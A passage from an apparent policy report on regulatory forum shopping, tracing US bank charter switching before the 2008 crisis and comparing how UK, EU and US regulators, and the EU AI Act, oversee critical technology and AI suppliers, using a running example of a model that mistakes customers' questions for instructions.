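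Ratings improved in both directions, from national to state and from state to national. If banks were only running from strict regulators to lenient ones, moves towards the stricter side should have made ratings worse. One explanation is that regulators welcome newcomers with generous ratings. Another is that a new regulator knows less than the old one, and Rezende gives two cases that fit it:

- The OCC rated Vineyard Bank 2 before accepting it in 2006. An OCC official later said the agency had not known about some of the measures that the previous regulators had taken to deal with the bank's problems.
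- Silverton Bank moved to the OCC in 2007 and went 17 months between full examinations, although the limit was 12. The OCC then lowered its rating from 2 to 5.

Both banks failed in 2009, as did Colonial Bank, whose change of regulator looks more deliberate. Colonial left the OCC for a state charter in 2008 while the OCC was working on a downgrade, and the OCC believed that its findings were the reason for the move.

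### The Office of Thrift Supervision

In November 2006 Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, said it would give up its national bank charter and become a thrift. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006) described the move, which involved $88.9 billion of assets, as a win for the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and a loss for the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The conversion took effect on 12 March 2007. Countrywide's chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, said the thrift charter matched the company's focus on property lending, according to National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Thrift Conversion OK'd*.

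The official inquiry into the financial crisis found another reason for Countrywide's switch, which Agarwal and colleagues summarise. The OCC had begun to look harder at Countrywide's property valuations, and the Federal Reserve had voiced doubts about "option ARMs", mortgages on which borrowers could pay so little that their debt grew. Mozilo's explanation may also be true, since a thrift charter is an obvious fit for a home lender. But Countrywide had made most of the loans that got it into trouble before it switched, so the change of regulator does not explain them.

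The OTS supervised the insurance group AIG because AIG owned a thrift, and the OTS generally supervised the whole of any group that owned one. A small part of a company could therefore determine who oversaw the rest, which in AIG's case included an enormous derivatives business. That was a serious weakness, but owning a thrift is not evidence that AIG sought a weak supervisor.

Washington Mutual, a thrift with about $300 billion of assets, failed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a report by a Senate subcommittee, found that over five years the Office of Thrift Supervision had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the thrift and at Long Beach, its subprime lending business. The agency recorded the deficiencies but did little else about them.

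The FDIC, as insurer, had its own legal power to examine Washington Mutual, but a 2002 agreement with the other regulators made that power much harder to use. The agreement required the FDIC to show that a bank posed a "heightened risk" to the insurance fund before examining it. According to the Senate report, the OTS used it to obstruct the FDIC's examinations. The regulators revised the agreement in 2010.

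The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that letting financial firms pick their regulators had led to "a race to the weakest supervisor". The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency took over supervising federal thrifts.

Regulators had already tried to make switching harder for troubled banks. The joint council of federal bank regulators (FFIEC, 2009) stated that a change of charter must not undermine current or planned action against a bank. It said that a regulator should turn away a bank facing serious enforcement, and should consult the FDIC before accepting one whose present regulator has given it a poor rating or plans to. The council also said the bank should keep its existing rating after the move. The Dodd-Frank Act added legal restrictions, and the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on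 Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks* (2012) gave guidance on how the agencies would apply them.

The reference to planned ratings matters because Colonial still had a rating of 2 when it left. The restrictions are less useful against a bank that moves before its regulator notices a problem.

### In defence of choice

Regulators can be too strict as well as too lenient. An examiner gets the blame when a bank fails but little credit when a new product works, so refusing is usually safer for the examiner. *Is Three a Crowd?* (Rosen, 2003) found evidence that switching regulators let banks escape examiners who wanted a "quiet life" and discouraged change to save themselves effort. Regulators also seemed to specialise, which helped banks that were changing strategy. Calomiris (2009) describes a traditional view among banking historians that competition improves supervision, because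 a regulator without rivals tends to forbid too much.

Many charter switches since the crisis look harmless. Most have been by small banks moving to state charters, and a law professor told the Richmond Fed that a state regulator is more likely to answer such a bank's phone call. Others are harder to judge. Colorado passed a law in 2023 that would apply its interest rate caps to loans from state banks based elsewhere, which has given consumer lenders a strong incentive to prefer national charters, according to Bank Director's *Does Your Bank's Charter Align With Its Strategy?*. A lender might describe such a switch as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, though Colorado borrowers might think it was meant to avoid the cap.

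The Cato Institute's *Don't Blame Competition Between Regulators* points out that Northern Rock failed although it had no choice of regulator, and that hardly any country besides the United States lets banks choose. If competition between regulators had caused the financial crisis, most of the world would have escaped it. This is a good argument against treating competition as the main cause, but competition could still have made the crisis worse in the United States.

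The crisis commission said regulators had plenty of power and chose not to use it. Fear of losing fees could explain some of that restraint. *Neglect and Inaction*, by the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer advocacy group, argues that the OTS and the OCC came to see banks as customers. But the Federal Reserve, which charges banks nothing for examinations, also failed to set sensible standards for mortgages.

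### When forum shopping does harm

Taken together, the banking evidence suggests four conditions under which forum shopping can do harm:

1. **A real choice.** The firm can decide which regulator it answers to. Banks in the examiner rotation could not, so they had no way to exploit the gap in ratings.
2. **Different strictness.** The new regulator would treat the firm more gently. This need not be a matter of policy, since Vineyard's new regulator may just have known less about it.
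3. **A low cost of moving.** Approval for a change of bank regulator usually takes 15 to 30 days, according to Rosen, and the bank keeps its buildings, staff and customers.
4. **No second regulator able to act.** The FDIC could have limited the damage at Washington Mutual if it had been free to examine the bank properly.

Removing any one of these four conditions should prevent most of the harm. If all four hold, harm is possible but not certain, because the firm may be switching regulators for a good reason or leaving one that was too strict. Lenient supervision can also do harm when no firm has sought it out, as may have happened at state banks that never considered switching regulators.

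### What an AI developer can choose

The developer in the earlier example, whose model mistakes questions for instructions, has at least three choices that could affect who oversees it: where to establish itself, what uses to declare for the model, and whether to sell the model alone or a finished product.

| Choice | Cost of changing it | Who could still act | Documented or only possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
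| Country of European headquarters | High once managers and staff are there | Other data protection authorities, with some delay; regulators of the firms that use the model | The effect on the lead authority is documented; choosing a country for its lenient regulator is possible |
| Declared use | Low | The regulator of any bank or supplier that uses the model | Possible |
| Model or finished product | Moderate, since the developer may give up customers | For a bare model, mainly the regulators of its users | Developers do sell both; choosing between them to avoid a regulator is possible |

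A company's location has the clearest legal effect on who regulates it, because it decides which data protection authority leads under the GDPR. Many American technology companies have operations in Ireland, but this does not prove forum shopping, since a company might also choose the country for its taxes, language or skilled workers. Moving is also much harder than changing a bank charter, and the other authorities can outvote the lead authority, so the more likely harm is delay.

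Declaring a different use would be much easier. The developer could prohibit customers in its terms from using the model for decisions about credit or debt, and still sell it to banks and energy suppliers. This would not protect the bank, because the financial regulator looks at how the bank treats its customers, not at the developer's terms. But if a law places duties on the developer according to the use it declares, the new wording could shift those duties to firms that cannot correct the model's parameters. A regulator could limit this by looking at how customers actually use the model, which the developer can often see when customers access it through an API.

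For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to a bank's choice of charter is the choice between selling a model and selling a finished product. A developer that closed its own chatbot and sold only the model would no longer deal directly with the public, and most of the oversight that comes with doing so would fall to its customers' regulators. Under the EU AI Act, who supervises a system can also depend on whether the same company provides both the system and its underlying model. Most developers probably decide whether to offer a chatbot for commercial reasons, since a popular one is worth far more than the trouble of dealing with another regulator.

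A developer that has only sold the bare model does not need to seek out a lenient sector regulator, because no sector regulator licenses it. Restrictions on switching regulators, like those for troubled banks, would not change that. Britain's shared competition powers come closer to solving the problem. They apply based on a firm's conduct, so a developer would remain subject to them however often it reorganised, though only for breaches of competition law.

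## How do financial regulators oversee one supplier that serves many firms?

No sector regulator licenses the AI developer in the running example, so none can simply order it to repair the model. Financial regulators already faced this problem with cloud computing, which banks rent from a few technology companies outside financial regulation. The UK and the EU responded with laws that let financial regulators oversee the most important suppliers directly. American bank regulators have had a similar power since 1962.

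### What one bank cannot see

A bank that hires a supplier has to check it, negotiate the contract and plan for the supplier's failure. The bank can do all of this well and still not know how many other banks depend on the same supplier.

Suppose ten banks each rely on a supplier with a 1% chance of a serious outage in any year. If they use ten different suppliers that fail independently, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one bank has an outage, but practically no chance that all ten do at once. If they share one supplier, the chance of any outage falls to 1%, but an outage would hit all ten banks at once. Each bank's risk is 1% in both cases, so no bank could see the difference from its own records. The public would notice it, because people can usually pay with another bank's card when one bank is down, but not when they all are.

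Backup plans can fail for the same reason. Ten banks may all plan to switch to the same second supplier, which has capacity for only one. Suppliers also rely on other suppliers. A bank might buy its credit assistant from a software company that uses an AI developer's model, which runs on Amazon's computers.

The Bank of England and the FCA collected evidence on this dependence in their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Outside companies supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77% for those they built, and 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms. Three suppliers made up 79% of the cloud and computing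 relationships that firms reported, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026). These figures are approximate because they are self-reported and only about 100 firms completed the whole survey.

### The UK: the Treasury designates, three regulators oversee

In the UK, a supplier becomes a critical third party only when the Treasury designates it. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) describes the process, which takes about six months:

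1. The financial regulators recommend a supplier. The Treasury can also act without a recommendation.
2. The Treasury writes to the supplier, which usually has three months to respond. The Treasury must also consult the financial regulators, and may consult other departments and regulators.
3. The Treasury decides whether a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It has to consider how much essential activities depend on those services, and how many financial firms use them and of what type.
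4. If the answer is yes, the Treasury makes regulations that name the supplier, without a debate or vote in Parliament. It also tells the supplier which of its services it considers material.
5. The regulators' rules then apply to the supplier. The regulators review the list regularly and can recommend removing a name.

Three regulators share oversight. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The Bank itself oversees payment systems and other financial infrastructure, and the FCA oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. This is close to concurrent jurisdiction, because all three can make rules for the same supplier, demand information from it and take enforcement action against it. The law requires them to coordinate, and they have a memorandum on how to do so.

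A critical third party must manage the risks to its important services, including risks from its own suppliers, cyberattacks and changes to its systems. It must also report major incidents to the regulators and to the financial firms that use it. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* adds that six general rules apply, including duties to act with skill and care and to be open with regulators. If a supplier breaks the rules, the regulators can criticise it publicly, attach conditions to its services or ban it from serving financial firms.

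A ban would be hard to use against a large cloud company, because suddenly stopping Amazon from serving banks would cause the kind of disruption the law is meant to prevent. The regulators will probably rely more on persuasion, publicity and conditions.

The rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but applied to no supplier until 13 July 2026, when the first designations came into force (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). The designations covered Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. The Treasury told MPs that these were the largest cloud suppliers to British finance, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

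The Treasury designated five more critical third parties on 17 November, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock provides investment management technology, Bloomberg provides financial data, and Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 provide payment or other financial technology. None of the nine is mainly an AI developer.

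The regulators have not yet decided how to charge for this work. In November they asked for views on the fees and for data on suppliers' income, including from companies that expect to be designated (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026). Some American regulators were anxious to keep their banks because of the fees the banks paid. A critical third party cannot switch to a more lenient British regulator, because the Treasury decides which suppliers are designated.

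### The EU: one Lead Overseer for each supplier

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers suppliers of information and communications technology to EU financial firms. The European Banking Authority, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, and the European Securities and Markets Authority decide which of these suppliers are critical and oversee them.

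These authorities start with data that individual banks lack. Every financial firm must keep a register of its technology contracts, and the authorities combine the registers to see which suppliers many firms use, as explained in ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They then apply four criteria:

- how a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, given the number and size of the firms that use it
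- how important those firms are to the financial system
- how far they rely on the supplier for critical or important functions
- how difficult it would be to replace the supplier.

The Lead Overseer for each critical supplier is whichever of the three authorities covers the largest share of the assets held by the supplier's financial customers. For example, if banks with €6 trillion of assets, insurers with €3 trillion and investment firms with €1 trillion all used one cloud company, the banking authority would lead. The authorities don't need to negotiate over who leads, and the supplier cannot easily influence the result.

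The Lead Overseer can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes. Staff from national regulators join its examination teams. The Lead Overseers use a joint oversight network to keep their plans consistent, and they can ask the European Central Bank and the EU's cybersecurity agency for technical advice.

If the Lead Overseer recommends a change, the supplier has 60 days to agree or explain why it will not comply. A supplier that does not answer, or does not explain itself adequately, can expect the Lead Overseer to disclose this publicly. National regulators then warn the financial firms that use the supplier, and the firms must take the risk into account. As a last resort, a national regulator can make a firm suspend its use of the service or end the contract.

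The Lead Overseer can impose daily penalties on a supplier that refuses to provide information, allow an inspection or report on what it has done about a recommendation. The penalty can reach 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum is €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total. A supplier could still openly reject a recommended repair without paying a penalty. The pressure to make the repair has to come from its customers, and the strength of that pressure depends on whether they can leave.

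The authorities published their first list in November 2025. It had 19 suppliers, and DORA requires the authorities to update it every year. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), the list included large cloud companies, data centres, network providers and suppliers of specialised financial technology. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom among the 19. As in the UK, no company that mainly develops AI models was on the list.

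British and EU authorities oversee several of the same suppliers and have signed a memorandum of understanding to coordinate their oversight and exchange information. Like other memoranda, it gives neither side new powers. It could spare suppliers from answering the same questions twice and help each side learn of incidents that began in the other's territory. Bloomberg has asked for "a coherent global approach", according to Wraight.

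### The US: examining the service as if the bank performed it

The US passed the Bank Service Company Act in 1962, when banks were beginning to outsource bookkeeping and cheque sorting. Under the Act, a federal bank regulator may examine a service that a supplier performs for a bank as if the bank were performing it on its own premises. The bank must tell its regulator about the arrangement within 30 days.

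The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC can examine a supplier without anyone designating it first. There are far too many suppliers to examine them all, so the agencies choose the most important ones and examine them jointly. A company with hundreds of bank customers can therefore have one examination instead of a separate visit from each agency. The agencies rate the supplier from 1 to 5, as they do banks, and make their report available to the supplier's bank customers. Their power to examine suppliers also extends to cloud computing. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon facility in Virginia.

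The American system also shows that gaps can arise when only some regulators have power over suppliers. Credit unions often use the same technology suppliers as banks, but Congress gave the credit union regulator authority over suppliers only from 1998 to 2001. After that, the regulator could only ask a supplier to cooperate, even when bank examiners were entitled to inspect the same company.

| | UK | EU | US |
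|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects suppliers | The Treasury, usually on the regulators' advice | The three EU financial authorities | The bank regulators choose which to examine |
| Who oversees them | The Bank of England, PRA and FCA jointly | One Lead Overseer for each supplier | The federal bank regulators, often jointly |
| What they look at | The resilience of important services to finance | Technology risks to financial firms | The service, as if the bank performed it |
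| Strongest way to stop a risky service | Ban the supplier from serving financial firms | Make firms suspend the service or end their contracts | Order the bank to stop using it |

### The Treasury Committee and the charge of "wait and see"

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the public and the financial system were exposed to potentially serious harm because regulators were not doing enough, and accused regulators of taking a "wait-and-see approach", as Computer Weekly reports. Its concerns included credit and insurance decisions that customers cannot understand, misleading financial advice from chatbots, and the industry's dependence on a few American technology companies.

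The committee made three main recommendations. The Bank and the FCA should run stress tests for market shocks caused by AI. The FCA should explain in practical terms how its consumer protection rules apply to AI, and what it expects of senior managers. The Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026. The committee could not see why the Treasury had been so slow to use its power to designate them.

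FIN's *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA rejected the criticism that they were taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. They answered that existing rules already applied to it. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), the Bank's deputy governor, Breeden, pointed to the Bank's 2023 principles on managing model risk, its meetings with firms and an expert group studying dependence on model suppliers. She wrote that firms had not yet adopted generative AI or AI agents in a way that would threaten the whole financial system, but that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly".

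On stress tests, Breeden described work on possible AI scenarios and on adding them to tests of firms' cyber defences and operations. Her response accepts much of the committee's reasoning but does not promise the separate stress test it wanted. In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). These can help a bank that wants to behave well, but they do not change what a supplier has to do.

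The Treasury promised its first designations by the end of the year. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia", according to Computer Weekly. Three months later the Treasury designated the four cloud companies, well before its deadline. Hillier welcomed the decision and said the government might eventually need to consider specific AI firms, according to HSF Kramer. Her statement was more cautious than the committee's January recommendation to designate the major AI providers by December.

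The committee had a good case on cloud computing. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had monitored reliance on cloud suppliers since 2018 and called for more oversight in 2021, but the first designation came five years after that call. In October 2025, before any supplier had been designated, a large cloud outage affected numerous financial firms. The case is harder to make for AI models, because a regulator that waits for evidence of heavy use may be acting sensibly. The 2026 survey gives some support to both sides. According to 凤凰网, 80% of the firms surveyed had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy.

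### A model that stays online but gives wrong answers

Suppose the Treasury had designated the developer in the running example. Its model is always available and answers within a second, but it still turns a bank customer's question about borrowing into a loan application.

The British rules would only partly help. They let regulators oversee the resilience of the services that a critical third party provides to finance, but the customer's problem is a bad answer from a service that works without interruption. If an update caused the fault, the rules on managing changes might apply, since a careful supplier should test updates and warn the banks about them. The regulators could also argue that a supplier that ignored repeated warnings failed to act with skill and care. But neither argument makes the regulators responsible for the accuracy or fairness of every answer, and they have not yet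 had to test these limits on an AI developer.

Suppose many banks used the same model to assess borrowers, and it underestimated the risk of the same kind of loan at all of them. The resulting losses could threaten financial stability even if the model never went offline. Regulators could reasonably call this a failure of the service and would have a strong reason to intervene. By contrast, a model that gave slightly worse answers to customers with foreign names might do great harm to those people without threatening the financial system. The FCA could act against the banks over their treatment of customers, but the powers over critical third parties would probably not help it to change the model.

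The EU rules allow slightly broader oversight, because the Lead Overseer assesses whether the supplier can ensure the quality of its services as well as their security and continuity. It is debatable whether "quality" includes the fairness of a model's answers, since the surrounding provisions concern technology risk. A separate EU law, the AI Act, covers AI models and gives financial supervisors a role in checking AI systems at banks.

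American law, as written, appears to give examiners the broadest authority. If a supplier's agent takes loan applications for a bank, examiners can review that work as if the bank's own staff were doing it, including whether it complies with lending law. But they would be reviewing only one use of the model. To find out why the model confuses questions with instructions, they would need access to the developer and people who understand how the developer trained it.

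In all three places, the quickest remedy may be for regulators to act through the bank, for example by telling it to require a signature before the assistant submits anything. That could protect the bank's customers within days, but it would not protect the energy supplier's customers.

### What would Ofgem and Ofcom find out?

The energy and communications regulators would know that the Treasury had designated the developer, because designations are public. The Treasury might also have consulted them before deciding, as it is allowed to do. After that, they would have no formal role in the oversight. The memoranda that the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* describes are between the three British financial regulators, and between them and the EU's financial authorities.

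After a serious incident, the supplier has to send information to the financial regulators and to the financial firms that use its services, but it does not have to inform an energy company that runs its debt-collection agent on the same model. Ofgem would not automatically learn that the FCA had asked three banks to work around the fault, although a financial regulator could pass on a warning where confidentiality rules allow.

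The regulators have some informal connections. An Ofcom observer has attended the AI Consortium, the expert group run by the Bank of England and the FCA. The group's discussions appear in the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). Breeden wrote that the Bank also works with the DRCF, to which Ofcom belongs. Ofgem, the energy regulator, is not a member, so it would probably be the last to receive information.

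Other sectors could still benefit without being told anything. If the financial regulators persuaded the developer to test its updates more carefully, everyone who used the same version through an API would get a better-tested model. But the developer might offer banks a special version with slower updates and extra checks, and leave everyone else on the ordinary one. The regulators would have little reason to object, because their job is to protect the financial system.

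### Should the Treasury designate AI developers?

The best argument for designation is that a bank often cannot get the information it needs. If four out of five firms depend largely on assurances from their suppliers, asking each firm to do more checks may only produce more copies of the same assurances. A regulator with legal powers can ask for the developer's test results and incident records once, on behalf of every bank. According to Financial News, when the regulators consulted on the rules, customers asked for more accountability and information from critical suppliers, while the suppliers wanted to limit their costs.

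The length of the process is another reason to begin early. The Treasury needs about six months after a recommendation, and the rules apply only once it has finished. Firms can adopt a new model much faster. In the 2026 survey, 40% of respondents rated critical dependence on suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within three years. The Mills Review, an independent review for the FCA, expected much of finance's important infrastructure to run on AI by 2030 and said that concentration among model providers might become a bigger source of risk.

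However, the legal test is whether a supplier's failure would threaten the financial system, and only about 7% of the AI systems in the survey were in the most important category. A bank that loses access to a chatbot can send customers to its call centre for a day, but a call centre cannot replace the computers that process its payments. Some banks could also change models fairly quickly, because rewriting their prompts and testing everything again is usually less work than moving all their data to another cloud. The market for models was less concentrated than the market for cloud services in 2024. The three largest model providers made up 44% of those that firms reported, compared with 73% for the three largest cloud providers, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024).

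Many banks also use models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which the regulators already oversee. That oversight covers part of the risk, because the cloud company can keep the service running and control who has access to it. But the cloud company cannot retrain a model that another company developed. A developer that sold to banks only through cloud companies might also appear to have few financial customers, so the Treasury would have to look at how much the banks depended on the model as well as who had signed the contracts.

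Designation could give banks false comfort. The Treasury says designation is not a judgement on a supplier's quality, security or reliability, but a salesperson may be tempted to present it as an endorsement. Banks remain responsible for what they buy, but a few might check a supplier less carefully if they knew three regulators were also looking at it.

These arguments are partly about different risks. The case for designation is strong when the sudden loss of a model would stop payments or lending at many banks, for the same reasons that apply to a cloud company. If a model instead misleads customers a few at a time, designation would mainly give regulators more information, and they would need other powers to order a fix.

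Regulators should soon have better evidence of how much firms depend on particular suppliers. From 18 March 2027, British financial firms will have to submit annual registers of their important suppliers, which the FCA expects to use to identify candidates for designation, according to Morrison Foerster. The Treasury's plan for AI in finance, published in July, already calls for an assessment of key AI and cloud providers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT publishes Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026). To be useful for AI, the registers would need to identify the model behind each product, because a list of software companies could hide that half of them use the same model.

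## How does EU law divide the oversight of general-purpose AI?

Under DORA, EU financial authorities can oversee a technology company only because financial firms depend on it. The AI Act covers AI in every sector, so it applies to all four products in the running example. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, shares enforcement with authorities in each member country.

The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose AI models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes two of its powers. The Office can require a developer to explain what a model can do and how it was trained. If the answers are insufficient, or if the panel of scientists that advises the Commission warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model through an API or the source code. A developer that refuses can face a fine.

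National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. The Act puts its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, which include tools that assess whether a person is likely to repay a loan. Under the article on national supervision, which the European Commission's *Article 74* reproduces in its current form, the authority depends on the use:

- For AI in a product that has its own EU safety law, such as a medical device, it is the regulator of that product.
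- For AI that a bank or another regulated financial firm provides or uses in direct connection with its financial services, it is the firm's financial supervisor.
- For most high-risk AI in policing, border control and the courts, it is the data protection authority or a similarly independent body.

A country can choose a different authority for products or finance if it makes sure that the authorities coordinate.

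### Article 75 since July 2026

The 2024 version of Article 75 gave the AI Office powers over an AI system when the same company had developed both the system and its underlying model. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old and new wording and shows that the 2024 version did not expressly exclude national authorities. The AI Office and national authorities might therefore have had something close to concurrent jurisdiction.

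The European Union chose exclusive jurisdiction instead in Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July. Only the AI Office may now enforce the AI Act against providers of two kinds of system:

- systems based on a general-purpose model, where one company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the model
- systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

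National authorities oversee some systems even if one company developed both the system and the model. These are systems related to regulated products, safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity supply, systems for the administration of justice, and systems provided by law enforcement bodies, border authorities or financial institutions. The exceptions do not cover systems that form part of very large platforms or search engines. As the article is worded, a bank whose credit tool formed part of a very large search engine would answer to the AI Office as the tool's provider.

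The AI Office's exclusive power covers a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. Every other deployer stays under national supervision. The regulation gives little explanation for this choice, but there are practical reasons for it. A popular system may have thousands of deployers across 27 countries, from banks to town councils, and national regulators already supervise many of them. Oversight can also involve questions about the deployer more than the technology, such as whether a bank's staff check the tool's results and what they tell a customer the tool has turned down.

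### Who supervises a credit tool?

Suppose the developer in the running example sells a finished tool that reads loan applications and estimates how likely each applicant is to repay. The developer made both the tool and the model, so the AI Office supervises it as the provider. If a bank builds a similar tool on the same model, the bank is the provider, and its financial supervisor oversees it. The table adds two variations and assumes the country has kept its financial supervisor in charge of AI at banks.

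| Who provides the credit tool | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises the bank that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | The AI Office | The financial supervisor |
| The bank itself | The financial supervisor | The financial supervisor |
| An unrelated software company | A national authority, probably the financial supervisor | The financial supervisor |
| A bank in the same group as the developer | The financial supervisor | The financial supervisor |

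In all four cases the AI Office still supervises the model.

The exception for financial institutions depends on who provides the tool, not on whether it is used for lending, so it does not cover a technology company that sells a credit tool. It matters mainly when a bank belongs to the same group as the model's developer or has developed its own general-purpose model.

An energy supplier might build the same kind of tool to judge whether a customer can afford a payment plan. Because the supplier is not a financial institution, responsibility would fall to the authority its country had chosen for such systems. Three authorities could therefore assess much the same judgement about household finances, produced by the same model.

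This division determines who enforces the AI Act, but the fault in the running example may not breach the Act. An assistant that files an unwanted loan application may not count as high-risk, because it is not assessing anyone's ability to repay. An agent that books a chargeable engineer visit may not count as high-risk either. The rules for models mostly require documentation and, for the most powerful models, measures against systemic risks. A tendency to mistake questions for instructions would probably count as a systemic risk only if it could cause harm on a very large scale. For most of the customers in the example, consumer law and the rules of each sector would matter more than the Act.

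### Could a developer choose its supervisor?

If a developer stopped selling its finished credit tool and offered only the model, its customers would build the credit tools and their national authorities would oversee them. The earlier wording referred only to "the same provider", so a developer might have avoided the AI Office more easily by moving its credit tool into a subsidiary. The 2026 regulation prevents this by treating the whole group as one provider.

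Branding could be another easy way to avoid the AI Office's jurisdiction, since it would need little more than a contract. Under the Act, a company can be a provider if it has another company develop a system and then sells it under its own name. Suppose the developer built the credit tool and an unrelated software company sold it under its own brand. The software company could argue that it was the provider and that the AI Office had no jurisdiction over the tool. The AI Office could reply that the developer had developed both the tool and the model. The article does not clearly settle this.

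It is less clear what a developer would gain. The AI Office and the national authorities enforce the same duties, so a developer would benefit only if one of them were slower, more lenient or less expert. Nobody can yet judge this, because the main duties for credit tools do not apply until December 2027. The AI Office also lacks one motive that American bank regulators had for attracting firms, because it is not funded by fees from the companies it supervises. It can recover the cost of a case from a company that broke the rules, but its fines go to the EU budget.

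The financial supervisor also keeps its authority over the bank no matter who sells the tool, and could order the bank to stop using it. The risk of harmful forum shopping therefore seems modest in finance. It may be greater where the deployer's regulator has no role under the AI Act, although that regulator could still apply its sector's law.

A developer might be able to avoid duties more easily than it can change supervisors. When a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over technical documentation, describe known limitations and give the customer technical access. The provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one, and one sentence in the terms of sale could be enough to do this. A bank that builds a high-risk system directly on a model has better protection, because the bank and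 the model's supplier must agree in writing what information and assistance the supplier will give.

### Requests, incident reports and limits on sharing

Suppose Portugal's authority suspects that the developer's own credit tool breaks the AI Act. It cannot open a case against the developer, so it has to ask the AI Office:

1. The authority writes a reasoned request. It names the company, describes the facts and the rule at issue, and explains why it suspects a breach.
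2. It sends the request through Portugal's single point of contact, the authority that handles such communications for the country.
3. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months it has to announce whether it intends to use its powers or explain why it will not.
4. If it goes ahead, it gives Portugal regular updates on major developments and reports the outcome.

The AI Office may decline to open proceedings. An early draft from the EU's national governments would have required it to open them whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. A later draft gave it a choice, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, and the final regulation kept that discretion. The arrangement resembles the British plan to replace market references with recommendations, except that the AI Office must give reasons by a fixed date.

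After a refusal, Portugal's authority could still act against Portuguese banks that use the tool, but it would have few other options. Article 75 has no equivalent of the three-month emergency measures that data protection authorities can take when a lead authority is slow. Even if a favourable answer came after four months, the AI Office would only then be starting its work.

If the AI Office does act, it has strong powers. It can inspect premises, order a company to give access to a system and explain it, accept binding commitments, and order a company to correct a breach. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €5 million a day, five times what a Lead Overseer can impose under DORA. The AI Office can also use these penalties to enforce an order to repair the product, which a Lead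 Overseer cannot do with its own.

The provider of a high-risk system normally reports a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened, within 15 days at most. If the AI Office supervises the system, the provider instead reports to the AI Office, which promptly passes the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is situated, even if the incident happened elsewhere.

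If a developer with its European base in Dublin sold a credit tool that discriminated against borrowers in Lisbon, the Irish authority would therefore receive the report. Article 75 does not specifically require the AI Office to send it to Portugal's financial supervisor, although the office could choose to. Because discrimination is a matter of fundamental rights, the AI Office should inform the national bodies that protect those rights, so a Portuguese equality body might learn of the problem before the financial supervisor did. As with Icesave, the home country's authority would know most about harm in another country.

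A national supervisor may also be unable to finish investigating a tool that a bank built itself, because the model's developer may have the evidence it needs. If the supervisor has tried properly to get the information and failed, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. This applies only to high-risk systems, so it would not help with an agent that books unwanted repair visits.

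Information the AI Office collects using its powers over AI systems may be used only to enforce the AI Act. Even between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the regulation's preamble allows reuse only if the company agrees. If the AI Office discovered why the model mistakes questions for instructions, it could share the finding with other AI Act authorities, but an energy regulator could not use it in a case about a supplier's licence.

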